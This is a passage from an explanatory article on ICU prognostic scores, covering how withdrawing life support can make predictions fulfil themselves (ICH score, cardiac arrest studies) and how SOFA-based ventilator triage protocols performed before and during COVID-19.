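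Rubenfeld (1998), in *Hippocrates in the ICU*, describes an earlier survey in which all the clinicians saw the same APACHE prediction of survival for each case. In many of the cases, equal numbers of clinicians still chose options at opposite ends of the range from comfort care to full treatment.

Doctors also differ in their willingness to stop treatment when the patient's wishes are clear. Christakis and Asch (1995), in *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support*, surveyed 485 internists in and around Philadelphia about four comatose patients. Withdrawal matched each patient's earlier goals and the family's current wishes, but 48% of the doctors were neutral or unwilling on average.

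The doctor's background predicted some of this reluctance. Doctors at major referral hospitals had nearly twice the odds of being more willing to withdraw life support. Compared with Protestant doctors, Catholic doctors had 55% lower odds and Jewish doctors 45% lower. Each additional year of age was associated with 2% lower odds, or about a third lower over 20 years.

Christakis and Asch also asked doctors how often they had cared for patients whose life support was withdrawn. Each additional point on their five-point scale of willingness to withdraw it was associated with about one more such patient a year. Willing doctors may have withdrawn life support more often, or working where withdrawal was common may have made them more willing. Once the analysis accounted for willingness, being Catholic or Jewish no longer predicted how many cases a doctor reported.

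Differences between hospitals can be larger still. In *End-of-life decisions* (2005), Wunsch, Harrison and colleagues analysed 118,199 admissions to 127 units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 1995 and 2001. The share of deaths in intensive care that followed a decision to withdraw all active treatment ranged from 1.7% in one unit to 96.1% in another, with the other units spread evenly between them. Differences in the patients, the size of the unit and the type of hospital did not explain the variation. After adjusting for these factors, the odds of withdrawal for similar dying patients would typically differ almost threefold between two units chosen at random.

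The data covered only the withdrawal of all active treatment. A unit that usually declined to start dialysis, or stopped one drug but continued the ventilator, would have appeared to withdraw treatment rarely, so some of the gap may reflect how units limited treatment rather than whether they did. As in the Level of Care study, severity had a limited role. Patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment had been much sicker on arrival than other patients, but among patients who died, the APACHE II physiology score did not significantly predict withdrawal.

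Many nurses think doctors within a single unit differ too. Gresiuk and Joffe (2011), in *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support*, surveyed nurses in four children's intensive care units. Of the 205 who replied, 152 disagreed that all their intensive care doctors had the same threshold for suggesting to a family that they limit or withdraw treatment. A family's first conversation about stopping treatment may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty that week.

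### What doctors tell families

In the Philadelphia study, 84% of doctors had thought about how disabled the patient might be after leaving intensive care, but only 39% had discussed this with the patient or family.

When doctors do discuss prognosis, they rarely use numbers. In a study of 50 family meetings, only 20% of doctors did. They mostly talked about the individual patient's chances, and they spoke only about what happens to similar patients in just five meetings. One doctor asked whether the family wanted to hear a prognosis before giving it, and seven checked that the family had understood. Hearing that someone is "very unlikely to survive" may be easier than hearing a percentage. But one doctor may mean a 2% chance and another 20%, and the family can't tell which their doctor means.

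Doctors often disagree about prognosis with the surrogates, usually family members, who make decisions for patients. *Divergent views on prognosis between doctors and surrogate decision makers* reports disagreement in 53% of cases. The doctors were more accurate on average, though the surrogates did much better than chance. Among 71 surrogates who were more optimistic than the doctor, 34 felt they had to keep up hope for the patient's benefit, 24 believed the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. Some of them had probably understood the doctor's prognosis, and a printed score would be unlikely to persuade someone who regards hope as a duty to the patient.

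Rubenfeld wrote in 1998 that few clinicians calculated an APACHE or MPM score before talking to a family about the end of life. This was an experienced specialist's impression, and he gave no count. Good counts are still hard to find. Rush University Medical Center says it is unclear how often clinicians use the one-year mortality score from its 2024 trial, even though the score is easy to calculate.

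### Comparing an algorithm with doctors

A claim that an algorithm predicts death better than doctors do is therefore hard to interpret. For the same imaginary patient, one specialist gave a 10% risk of death and another 69%, so an algorithm could be better than one of them and worse than the other. Doctors' confidence also matters. In Philadelphia, their AUC for six-month mortality was 0.90 when they were confident and 0.70 when they were not, so a model with an AUC of 0.80 for all patients might help mainly when doctors are unsure. It might not help even then, because the patients who puzzle doctors may also be the ones a model ranks badly.

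Measuring how often an algorithm matches doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment would not solve the problem, because those decisions also reflect beliefs about what the patient wants and which lives are worth prolonging. An algorithm that matched decisions in the British unit where 96% of deaths followed withdrawal would often have failed to match those in the unit where fewer than 2% did, and neither result would show which unit treated its patients better.

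Hospital records rarely contain enough information to distinguish these judgments. The British database recorded each patient's physiology and the time of the decision to withdraw treatment, but not what the doctor expected or what the family said. The Level of Care researchers knew what doctors expected only because they asked them every day. Without such questions, an algorithm's developers can learn from the records that a patient died after doctors stopped the ventilator, but not whether the doctors thought survival impossible, expected severe disability, or believed the patient would have refused further treatment.

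## Brain haemorrhage and cardiac arrest, where a prediction can cause the death it predicts

Most hospital deaths after severe brain injury follow a decision by doctors to stop life support. In two Dutch trauma centres, 123 of 170 deaths after head injury followed such a decision, according to *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*. Doctors usually stop life support because they expect the patient never to wake, or to wake severely disabled.

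In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) imagine Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but the prediction was self-fulfilling, as the Riyadh team had said of both doctors' and computers' predictions, so nobody will ever find out if it was mistaken. A statistical model adds a further problem, because its developers use deaths like Hans's to calculate the next patient's chances.

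### How a 20% chance becomes a 4% chance

Suppose 100 patients arrive with a bad score, and 20 of them would survive with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 80 of the 100, and their choice is unrelated to who would recover. All 80 die, including 16 who would have lived. Of the 20 who stay on treatment, four survive. The hospital's records show four survivors among 100 patients with this score, so a model trained on those records predicts a 4% chance of survival.

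Someone then tests the model on the next 100 such patients. If doctors again stop treatment for 80 of them, four survive and the prediction is exactly right. The model looks perfectly calibrated because the test data contain the same withdrawals as the training data. Testing it in a second hospital would not help if doctors there behaved the same way.

The 4% is a correct forecast of survival under current practice, but a family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the chance of survival if it continues, which is 20%. Doctors who believe the 4% might withdraw life support from 95 of the next 100 patients. One of the 100 would then survive, and a model retrained on those patients would predict 1% survival.

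The size of the error depends on how well doctors choose. If all 80 patients had been certain to die anyway, 20 would have survived and the records would have given the right answer. Real doctors presumably choose better than chance but not perfectly, and the records can't show how well they choose.

### The ICH score

Bleeding into the brain, or intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH), kills about 40% of patients within 30 days. The best-known severity score for it is the ICH score, which Hemphill, Bonovich and colleagues derived in *The ICH score* (2001) from the records of patients treated in 1997 and 1998. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that there were only 152 of these patients, and lists the points that make up the score.

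| Finding on arrival | Points |
|---|---|
| Coma scale 13 to 15 (15 is fully alert) | 0 |
| Coma scale 5 to 12 | 1 |
| Coma scale 3 or 4 | 2 |
| At least 30 cm³ of blood | 1 |
| Blood in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles | 1 |
| Bleeding in the brainstem or cerebellum | 1 |
| Age 80 or over | 1 |

An 82-year-old with a coma scale score of 10 and a 40 cm³ haemorrhage that has reached the ventricles scores 4. In the original group, 97% of patients with that score died. A later study, *The Intracerebral Hemorrhage Score: A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, found that 71% did. Among patients who scored 3, 49% died in the later study, compared with 72% in the original group.

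Better care or a different mix of patients might explain some of the gap, as with any ageing score, and so might fewer withdrawals of care. But doctors still withdrew care from 57% of the patients who died in the later study, so even its lower death rates may overstate the risk under full treatment.

Becker and colleagues raised this concern in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (2001), published the same year as the score. Of the 87 consecutive patients they studied, 30 died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. When they added withdrawal to a statistical model of outcome, every other variable lost its predictive value. They concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome.

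That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Patients with severe brain injuries almost always die when support is withdrawn, so a variable that records withdrawal nearly records death itself. It would have displaced the other variables even if all 23 patients had been beyond saving. In the same study, 9 of the 27 patients with the worst signs (deep unconsciousness and more than 60 cm³ of blood) survived, which is simpler and more persuasive evidence.

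### Hospitals that limit treatment early

J. Claude Hemphill, who led the development of the ICH score, also compared 234 Californian hospitals in a study of 8,233 patients with brain haemorrhage, described in *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect* (Hemphill, 2007). Patients had higher odds of dying in hospitals that often wrote do-not-resuscitate orders within 24 hours of admission, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, race, insurance and other illnesses, and for the type of hospital.

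In principle, a do-not-resuscitate order rules out only resuscitation. But the hospitals that wrote the most early orders also put fewer patients on ventilators and operated on fewer, and their patients went home or died sooner. Hemphill took the rate of early orders as a sign of general pessimism and did not think that orders for some patients were causing the deaths of others.

The discharge records had no coma scores, so the researchers used mechanical ventilation as a stand-in for coma. But ventilation is one of the treatments that pessimistic hospitals use less. A comatose patient who was not ventilated would have looked less ill in the analysis than they were, and their death would have looked more avoidable. The study still supports a link between a hospital's habits and its patients' deaths, but its size is uncertain.

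Hemphill and Becker later co-authored a more direct test. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed patients who received no new do-not-resuscitate order in their first five days. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a University of Maryland teaching site, 20.2% of the 109 patients died within 30 days, about 30 percentage points below the rate the ICH score predicted.

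The 109 patients came from a pool of 417, and 148 others in that pool had received an order before the fifth day. Families and doctors probably chose those orders for the patients who looked worst in ways that a five-item score leaves out. The patients left in the study would then have done better than the score predicted even if the orders had made no difference.

Doctors seem to have information that the score lacks. In a study published in 2016, attending physicians' early predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with patients' condition at three months, compared with 0.50 for the ICH score. The researchers excluded patients for whom doctors recommended comfort care, which removes the most obvious way for a prediction to be self-fulfilling. So some of the patients whose treatment doctors limit are sicker than their scores suggest, and a study that compares them with other patients on the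 score alone will overstate the harm of limiting treatment.

### What doctors recommend when they see a score

A pessimistic score can fulfil itself only if doctors act on it. SUPPORT's forecasts had hardly changed treatment, but few of them were extreme. Zahuranec, Fagerlin and colleagues (2016), in *Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage*, tested scores that ranged from hopeless to encouraging. They sent American neurologists and neurosurgeons two written cases and randomly varied the patient's age and depth of coma. Half of the doctors also saw a validated score's estimate of the patient's chance of living independently at 90 days.

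The 742 doctors disagreed widely, whether or not they had a score. Their estimates of the risk of death within 30 days ranged from 0% to 80% for the mildest version of the case, and from 5% to 100% for the most severe.

Doctors shown a score of 0%, meaning the patient had no chance of independence, had 61% higher odds of recommending less intensive treatment than doctors who saw the same case without a score. Doctors shown a score of 66% had 38% lower odds than those without a score, and a score of 13% made no difference. The effect of the 0% score weakened to a statistically nonsignificant trend when the researchers grouped the recommendations into just two categories, limited and full treatment.

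Only 22% of the doctors replied, and recommending treatment on paper is easier than withdrawing it from a real patient. Each doctor answered either with or without scores, so the experiment also can't show that anyone changed their mind. But it does suggest that scores influence recommendations most when they are extreme. Past withdrawals of treatment push predictions towards the pessimistic extreme, and Zahuranec and colleagues note that existing scores may be biased because they come from patients whose doctors often limited treatment.

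### Early withdrawal after cardiac arrest

No ethics committee would let researchers stop life support at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened to patients who died after withdrawal if treatment had continued. They usually do this by propensity matching. They calculate how likely doctors were to stop treatment for each patient, given facts such as age and heart rhythm, then pair each patient whose treatment was stopped with one who had a similar likelihood but whose treatment continued.

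One such analysis used data from a North American trial that ran from 2007 to 2009. Among 4,265 people who reached hospital after a cardiac arrest and lived at least an hour, doctors withdrew treatment from 919 within about three days because of a poor neurological outlook. These patients made up a third of all deaths. The researchers matched 916 of them with similar patients who had no early withdrawal. Of those comparison patients, 25% survived and 16% left hospital with reasonably good function. At those rates, early withdrawal would lead to about 2,300 avoidable deaths a year in the United States, including nearly 1,500 people who could have recovered well.

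May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019), in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, reached a similar estimate from 2,688 patients in 24 hospitals. All 459 patients whose life support was withdrawn early died, while 21% of the matched patients without early withdrawal had a good outcome.

Both estimates depend on whether the matched patients were alike. The North American researchers had no detailed information about patients' neurological condition, before or after they reached hospital. Their comparison group could therefore include patients who woke up the next morning, and doctors don't withdraw life support from a patient who is awake. This would make early withdrawal look more harmful than it was. The comparison group also included patients whose treatment doctors stopped after the third day. Some of them might have lived if treatment had continued,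 which would make early withdrawal look less harmful than it was. The researchers could not tell how far these errors cancelled out.

The evidence on head injury follows the same pattern. *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes a matched analysis within TRACK-TBI, a large study of traumatic brain injury. The analysis suggested that a substantial proportion of patients who died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn might have survived and been at least partly independent a year later.

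*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026), a review, mentions documented cases in which doctors postponed withdrawing treatment so that the patient could donate organs, and the patient then recovered well. These few direct observations prove that the mistake happens, but not how often.

### Asking experts who might have lived

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate the missing outcomes without matching. Their records from one American centre covered 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 had died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Treatment had been withdrawn from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 had died from organ failure or another arrest, and earlier limits on treatment might have contributed.

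Groups of three or four specialists, drawn from a panel of 38, reviewed each case by video with the original brain scans and recordings. Each specialist then privately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts put the patient below it | At least one put the patient at or above it | All put the patient at or above it |
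|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The 64% includes every patient whom at least one expert gave a better than 1% chance, so it does not mean that two-thirds of these patients would have recovered. If each of the 913 had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have lived. The disagreement matters more for families, because in nearly half of all cases the experts could not agree whether the chance was above or below 1%.

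The experts performed well on 30 disguised cases of patients who had recovered, never rating the chance of recovery below the 25% to 50% band. But nobody could check their estimates for the patients who died. Elmer and colleagues point out that the experts knew how these patients had died and had developed their expertise without feedback. When patients die after life support is withdrawn, the specialist never learns which of them might have recovered, so expert estimates may be too pessimistic in the same way as a model's.

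### When a harmful model becomes more accurate

In the opening example, the model's accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy can also improve as patients come to harm, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when this happens.

The paper uses a deliberately simple setting with two groups of patients, such as those with good and bad scores, and the proportion in each group stays the same. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted outcome is above a threshold. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after doctors start using it as before, and harmful if a group's outcomes get worse.

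Let p₁ be a group's chance of survival with treatment and p₀ its chance without. Two results matter for intensive care:

- If p₁ is at least as high as p₀ in both groups, and each group contains both survivors and deaths before and after, a model used to reserve treatment for patients with good predicted survival is always self-fulfilling.
- If doctors used to treat everyone and now leave out a group for which p₁ is higher than p₀, the model is harmful.

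A life-saving treatment meets both conditions if doctors stop it when the model predicts a low chance of survival. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so a good validation study gives no protection.

Suppose that, besides the 100 patients with a bad score, 20 of whom survive with treatment, there are 100 with a good score, 60 of whom survive. When everyone is treated, the score's AUC is 0.71. If doctors stop treating the bad-score group and only four of them survive, 16 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.82. If doctors instead give that group extra care and double its survivors to 40, the AUC falls to 0.60. A hospital that judged the score by its AUC would keep it after the extra deaths and might scrap it after the improvement in survival.

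The paper also proves that a model that was well calibrated on past patients stays so only if doctors treat every group as they did before, or change treatment only where it makes no difference. A model trained while everyone received treatment would correctly give the bad-score group a 20% chance of survival. Once doctors acted on that prediction and survival fell to 4%, the prediction would look far too high. Updating the model on recent data, the standard fix, would lower the prediction to 4%, restore its calibration and hide the harm. In the opening example, the 4% model stayed calibrated because doctors were withdrawing life support just as often before the model existed.

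Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their theorems only for cases where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In brain haemorrhage, doctors already withdraw support from some patients and not others, for reasons that vary, so the theorems do not cover it. The researchers leave that case, and models with more than two groups, to future work. In simulations, they did find harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, some of which gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

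### Waiting, and having enough evidence to stop

European guidelines tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before making a neurological prognosis. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a current trial, requires this wait. It also has an outside physician assess the patient without recommending whether to stop treatment.

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, tested whether waiting is enough. They studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support after the 72 hours, typically on the sixth day, and compared them with patients from hospitals in South Korea and Italy where doctors rarely or never withdraw it. The guidelines call for at least two of several warning signs, which include results from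 brain scans and tests of the brain's electrical activity, before doctors predict a poor outcome.

Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two signs. None of their matched counterparts recovered well, and neither did any of the other Korean and Italian patients with two signs. With no good recoveries among these 413 people, the true rate of good recovery is probably below 0.7%, by the rule of three. The prediction seems to have been right for patients with at least two signs.

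The other 194 withdrawals are much more troubling. Among all matched patients, 18% of the Koreans and 26% of the Italians had a good outcome at six months, compared with at most one patient in the withdrawal group. The paper's abstract reports these percentages for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but its results table reports them for all matched patients. Since nobody with two signs recovered well, the rate of good outcomes among the rest was roughly 37% in Korea and 46% in Italy.

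Waiting longer did not help by itself. Doctors who stopped treatment later than the median had found two warning signs in the patient less often than those who stopped earlier, and their patients' counterparts recovered more often. Waiting helps when it lets doctors collect better evidence or see the patient improve. A doctor who waits a week and then stops treatment for lack of progress has gained little protection against error.

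### The limits of data from elsewhere

Countries where withdrawal of treatment is rare provide the closest evidence of what happens when treatment continues, but their patients differ from those in the trials. A heart problem caused 91% of the arrests in the trials and only 65% in the Korean and Italian groups. Lagebrant and colleagues found Korean matches for 60% of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn and Italian matches for 33%. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who never formally withdraw treatment may still treat patients less vigorously when they expect a poor outcome. If so, even these data include some deaths caused by the prediction.

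One comparison in the study also seems to contradict its main finding. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, rather than only those whose doctors withdrew treatment, good outcomes were equally common with and without a practice of withdrawal, at 31% to 32%. If withdrawal had prevented many recoveries, good outcomes should have been less common where doctors practised it. But the estimated loss was about 88 good outcomes among 2,768 trial patients, or three percentage points, and a small difference in care or in the patients could easily hide a loss of that size.

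Some hospitals have reported a few such patients. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* would be the most reassuring of these reports to a German-speaking reader. It comes from a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days.

Some of its patients stayed on life support despite poor test results and left hospital in a coma or unresponsive. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. This result fits the finding about patients with two warning signs, and it depends on equally careful testing.

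### Estimating survival under continued treatment

A developer who has only ordinary hospital records must decide how to count patients who died after withdrawal of life support. Counting them all as inevitable deaths gives the 4% in the opening example. Treating them all as possible recoveries is no more helpful, because it would raise the share of good outcomes in Elmer and colleagues' data from 26% to 86%.

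Leaving them out gives the correct estimate of 20% in the opening example, where four of the remaining 20 patients survive, but only because the doctors chose at random which patients to keep treating. If they had instead kept treating the 20 patients who seemed most likely to survive, and ten had survived, the estimate would have been 50%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment, so that a doctor could see the patient's chance of survival if life support continues. To build one from existing records, developers have to adjust for everything that influenced both the decision to stop treatment and the patient's chances. They also need records of some similar patients whose treatment continued. If every doctor stops treatment for a certain kind of patient, the records contain no information about how those patients would fare if it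 continued, however many such patients there are.

Expert estimates could fill some of these gaps, as Elmer and colleagues propose. They warn against simply averaging the estimates, because experts may reach them in fundamentally different ways, and suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic might instead define a credible range. A family would then hear, for example, "between 1% and 10%", which is less comforting than a single figure but more accurately reflects what is known.

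It is easier to test whether doctors should use a model at all. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that gives the model to a random selection of caregivers, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers who don't have it, much as SUPPORT did with its forecasts. Such a trial would need to count severe disability as well as death. Among Lagebrant and colleagues' matched patients with two or more warning signs, 15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians were alive at six months. All of these survivors were severely disabled, and some would not have wanted the treatment that kept them alive.

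## Triage scores for ventilators and beds before and during COVID-19

Doctors who withdraw life support after a brain injury are usually judging whether that patient can recover. In a pandemic, doctors may have to refuse a ventilator to a patient who could recover, because someone else has a better chance. From 2006, planners in Canada and the United States wrote rules for this kind of triage in advance. Most of the rules relied on a severity score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA).

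### How SOFA works

European intensive care specialists drew up SOFA at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. Staff give each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, based on the worst values in the past 24 hours, so the total ranges from 0 to 24. The table simplifies the version from Christian (2006) in *Critical Care During a Pandemic*, the report of a working group that advised the Canadian province of Ontario.

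| Organ system | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in) | over 400 | 400 or less | 300 or less | 200 or less | 100 or less |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per µL) | over 150 | 150 or less | 100 or less | 50 or less | 20 or less |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Circulation | normal | mean pressure under 70 | low-dose drug support | medium dose | high dose |
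| Brain (coma scale) | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5 or more |

A hypothetical 55-year-old with COVID-19 pneumonia has an oxygen ratio of 90, which gives 4 points. A mean blood pressure of 65 adds 1 point and a creatinine of 1.3 adds another. Everything else is normal, so the SOFA score is 6.

The Ontario group looked for an existing triage system for intensive care and found none. Scores such as APACHE predicted deaths reasonably well but were too cumbersome for a short-staffed hospital. SOFA needs only a few routine tests and works for many diseases, which mattered because patients with influenza would need the same beds as other patients.

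Christian wrote that nobody had yet used SOFA to ration care but that its designers had rationing in mind. Other accounts of its origin disagree. According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, SOFA was originally meant to measure how ill patients with sepsis were, and later researchers turned it into a predictor of death.

### The Ontario protocol, step by step

The planners' model of a severe influenza pandemic predicted that influenza patients alone would need 171% of Ontario's intensive care beds and 118% of its ventilators. Other patients already filled more than 90% of the beds. Hospitals were to cancel operations, open extra units and spread their trained staff more thinly before starting triage. In their report, the planners insisted that nobody should treat the protocol as a first step towards rationing in ordinary times.

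A patient first had to need intensive care because of failing lungs or dangerously low blood pressure that a ward could not manage. A triage officer then checked a list of exclusions, which included some cardiac arrests, severe burns with other risk factors, metastatic cancer, severe cognitive impairment, end-stage heart, lung or liver disease, and age over 85. Anyone who met an exclusion would get ward treatment or palliative care.

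The planners excluded patients for different kinds of reasons. Some would probably die even in intensive care. Others might survive, but would need a great deal of intensive care to do so. A third group had chronic diseases that gave them a more than 50% chance of dying within a year or two anyway. The planners at first left age out because they doubted that it predicted survival well across intensive care as a whole. They added the limit of 85 after experts and others they consulted asked for one.

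Everyone else got a colour based on their SOFA score, and officers repeated the assessment after two days and after five.

| Colour | On arrival | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: no intensive care | Exclusion, or score above 11 | Exclusion, score above 11, or 8–11 and unchanged | Exclusion, score above 11, or below 8 and unchanged |
| Red: highest priority | 7 or less, or one failing organ | Below 11 and falling | Below 11 and falling steadily |
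| Yellow: intermediate | 8–11 | Below 8 and unchanged | Below 8, down by less than 3 points in 72 hours |
| Green: can leave or wait | No significant organ failure | Off the ventilator | Off the ventilator |

The reassessments capped how much care one person could use. Christian compared this to rationing intravenous fluid in a refugee camp, where ten litres might fail to save one patient in deep shock but could save five or ten others treated early.

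The 55-year-old with a score of 6 would start as red. If the score stayed the same, the code would change to yellow after two days and blue after five. Staff would then take the ventilator away from a patient who had arrived with the highest priority and had not got any worse.

The cut-off of 11 was based on evidence that more than 90% of patients above it died even with full treatment. (The report's tables exclude only patients above 11, but its text also excludes those at 11, so a patient scoring exactly 11 could be yellow or blue.) In later data on American intensive care patients from 2014 and 2015, only about half of those with scores of 12 or more died in hospital.

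### Triage officers

Ontario's planners gave the decision to triage officers, ideally senior doctors with special training. The officers would answer to a central committee with "absolute command and control" over intensive care resources. Officers could not adjust the rules, because patients in different hospitals would then face different standards. A doctor who thought the protocol gave the wrong result for a patient could ask the committee for an exception, and the patient would sometimes get a 48-hour trial of treatment. The planners suggested that a panel of retired intensive care doctors and judges hear disputes remotely.

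The doctor at the bedside could then keep advocating for the patient while someone else weighed the competing claims. The province would also have adopted the rule publicly, which answers one objection to Bihari's proposal at Guy's. But the arrangement creates a job that few people have done. Planners at Hamilton's hospitals in Ontario wondered who was qualified and what would happen when one officer was needed in two places at once.

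*A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* (Christian, Hamielec and colleagues, 2009) tested the system on the records of 234 past patients from two hospitals. Four intensive care doctors acted as triage officers after an hour's training. They saw each patient's SOFA scores one day at a time and did not know who had survived. Two officers independently assigned each patient a triage code, and the lead investigator settled any disagreement.

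The researchers had said they would call the protocol usable if officers felt confident in at least 90% of decisions and fewer than 5% of cases needed a third opinion. The officers felt confident in 68% of decisions, and 55% of cases needed a third opinion. The two officers at each hospital mostly agreed about patients on arrival, but by the fifth day, agreement at one hospital was no better than chance.

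One officer accounted for much of the disagreement, and the arbitrator nearly always sided with that officer's partner, so better selection and training might help. But the officers had a calculated score and a table of cut-offs, three of the four had helped to draft the protocol, and they still applied it inconsistently to tidy case summaries. A tired doctor in an overwhelmed hospital would be unlikely to do better.

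The colours on arrival did separate patients by risk. Survival was 94% for red, 63% for yellow and 25% for blue. Over the whole stay, officers coded 93 patients blue or excluded them, and 30 of these patients survived. If being coded blue or excluded counts as a prediction of death, the prediction was wrong for 32% of these patients, who made up 18% of all survivors.

The reassessments performed worst. Seventeen patients were moved to the blue category only because their scores had not improved after two or five days. Thirteen of them (76%) survived, a higher rate than the 71% for the whole group.

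Even so, the protocol might save lives in a real shortage. It would have freed 568 of 1,152 ventilator days, enough for roughly 80 more patients at the average length of ventilation. Even if all 30 survivors coded blue had died, the protocol would have saved lives overall as long as a ventilator raised the new patients' chance of survival by more than about 38 percentage points. A ventilator probably would do that for people who would otherwise suffocate. But if the extra patients never came, the hospital would have lost up to 30 people without saving anyone else. The result therefore depends heavily on when officials activate the protocol, a question Christian left open.

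### American crisis standards of care

American states called their emergency plans crisis standards of care. Under all of them, hospitals would give priority to the patients most likely to survive instead of treating people in order of arrival. According to Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021), 20 of 26 ventilator policies surveyed at American hospitals used SOFA. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* (2020) counted 52 distinct triage protocols in the literature.

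Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three influential systems that used the same score with different cut-offs. A patient with a score of 8 had first priority under the system developed in Maryland but second priority under those from Pennsylvania and New York. A score of 12 put a patient in the last group in Pennsylvania and New York, while Maryland's last group began at 15.

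Some plans also considered how long patients were expected to live after recovering. Massachusetts, for example, converted SOFA scores into 1 to 4 points and added 2 points for serious chronic illness or 4 for illness likely to cause death within a year. Patients with totals of 1 or 2 had the highest priority and those with totals of 6 to 8 the lowest. Even the worst SOFA score gave a patient only 4 points, so nobody without a chronic illness could fall into the lowest group.

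These differences affected which patients would lose out. A 2020 study applied New York's rules and a rival framework by White and Lo to more than 40,000 past admissions of patients on ventilators. There was little agreement between the two on which patients should have the lowest priority, Pal reported in Physician's Weekly. A patient refused under one formula might have been accepted under the other, though both sets of planners were trying to save the most lives.

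### How SOFA performed in COVID-19

Robert Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia in 18 intensive care units in the south-western United States. They used scores from before doctors put the patients on ventilators, which is when a triage officer would have needed the scores. Healio reports an AUC of 0.59 for SOFA, little better than guessing. Age alone reached 0.66. Nearly 60% of the patients died or went into hospice care.

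The patients' similar organ scores explain much of the failure. More than four in five patients had 3 or 4 points for their lungs, and over 90% had 0 or 1 for circulation, clotting and liver. They resembled the hypothetical 55-year-old, with one badly failing organ and five that worked fairly well. Adding up points for six organs can't rank patients well when nearly all of them have the same organ failing.

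SOFA did better in more varied groups. A Massachusetts priority score that combined SOFA with chronic illness or life expectancy had an AUC of 0.79 among patients with and without COVID-19. That score might therefore have helped a triage officer somewhat in choosing between a COVID-19 patient and someone with septic shock. But in the spring of 2020, many of the choices would have been between two COVID-19 patients.

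In January 2022, long after the first surge, researchers published a score for ventilated COVID-19 patients that reached 0.75 in a validation group, against 0.59 for SOFA. Christian's group had expected this delay in 2006. They intended their protocol to cover only the first days or weeks of a pandemic, until a central committee could revise it with data on the new disease.

Adding age would have been quicker, since every hospital already recorded it. But a rule that puts older people last is also a judgment about whose life to save, even if it includes age only because age predicts death.

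### What the protocols would have done

No hospital could ethically test these rules by removing ventilators, so researchers applied them to the records of patients who had been treated normally. *Modeling outcomes using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* used rules adapted from New York's 2015 guidelines on 205 people who had needed ventilators at three New York City hospitals in March and April 2020. The rules would have coded 117 of them (57%) blue at some point in the first five days. Of those, 28 (24%) survived, making up 43% of all survivors.

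About 42% of patients who were never blue survived. If staff had given all 117 ventilators to new patients with similar chances, about 48 would have lived instead of 28. This gain of 20 lives assumes that another patient was waiting each time a ventilator became free. Doctors would also have had to remove ventilators from 28 people who were going to recover.

A larger simulation at another New York hospital system followed 884 COVID-19 patients for longer and gave a worse result. The state's rules would have withheld or removed the ventilator in 84% of cases, but more than a third of these patients had survived. Only 65 people, about 18% of the actual survivors, would have kept their ventilators throughout. The simulation removed ventilators whether or not anyone else needed them, so it measures how severe the rules were and does not estimate deaths in a shortage.

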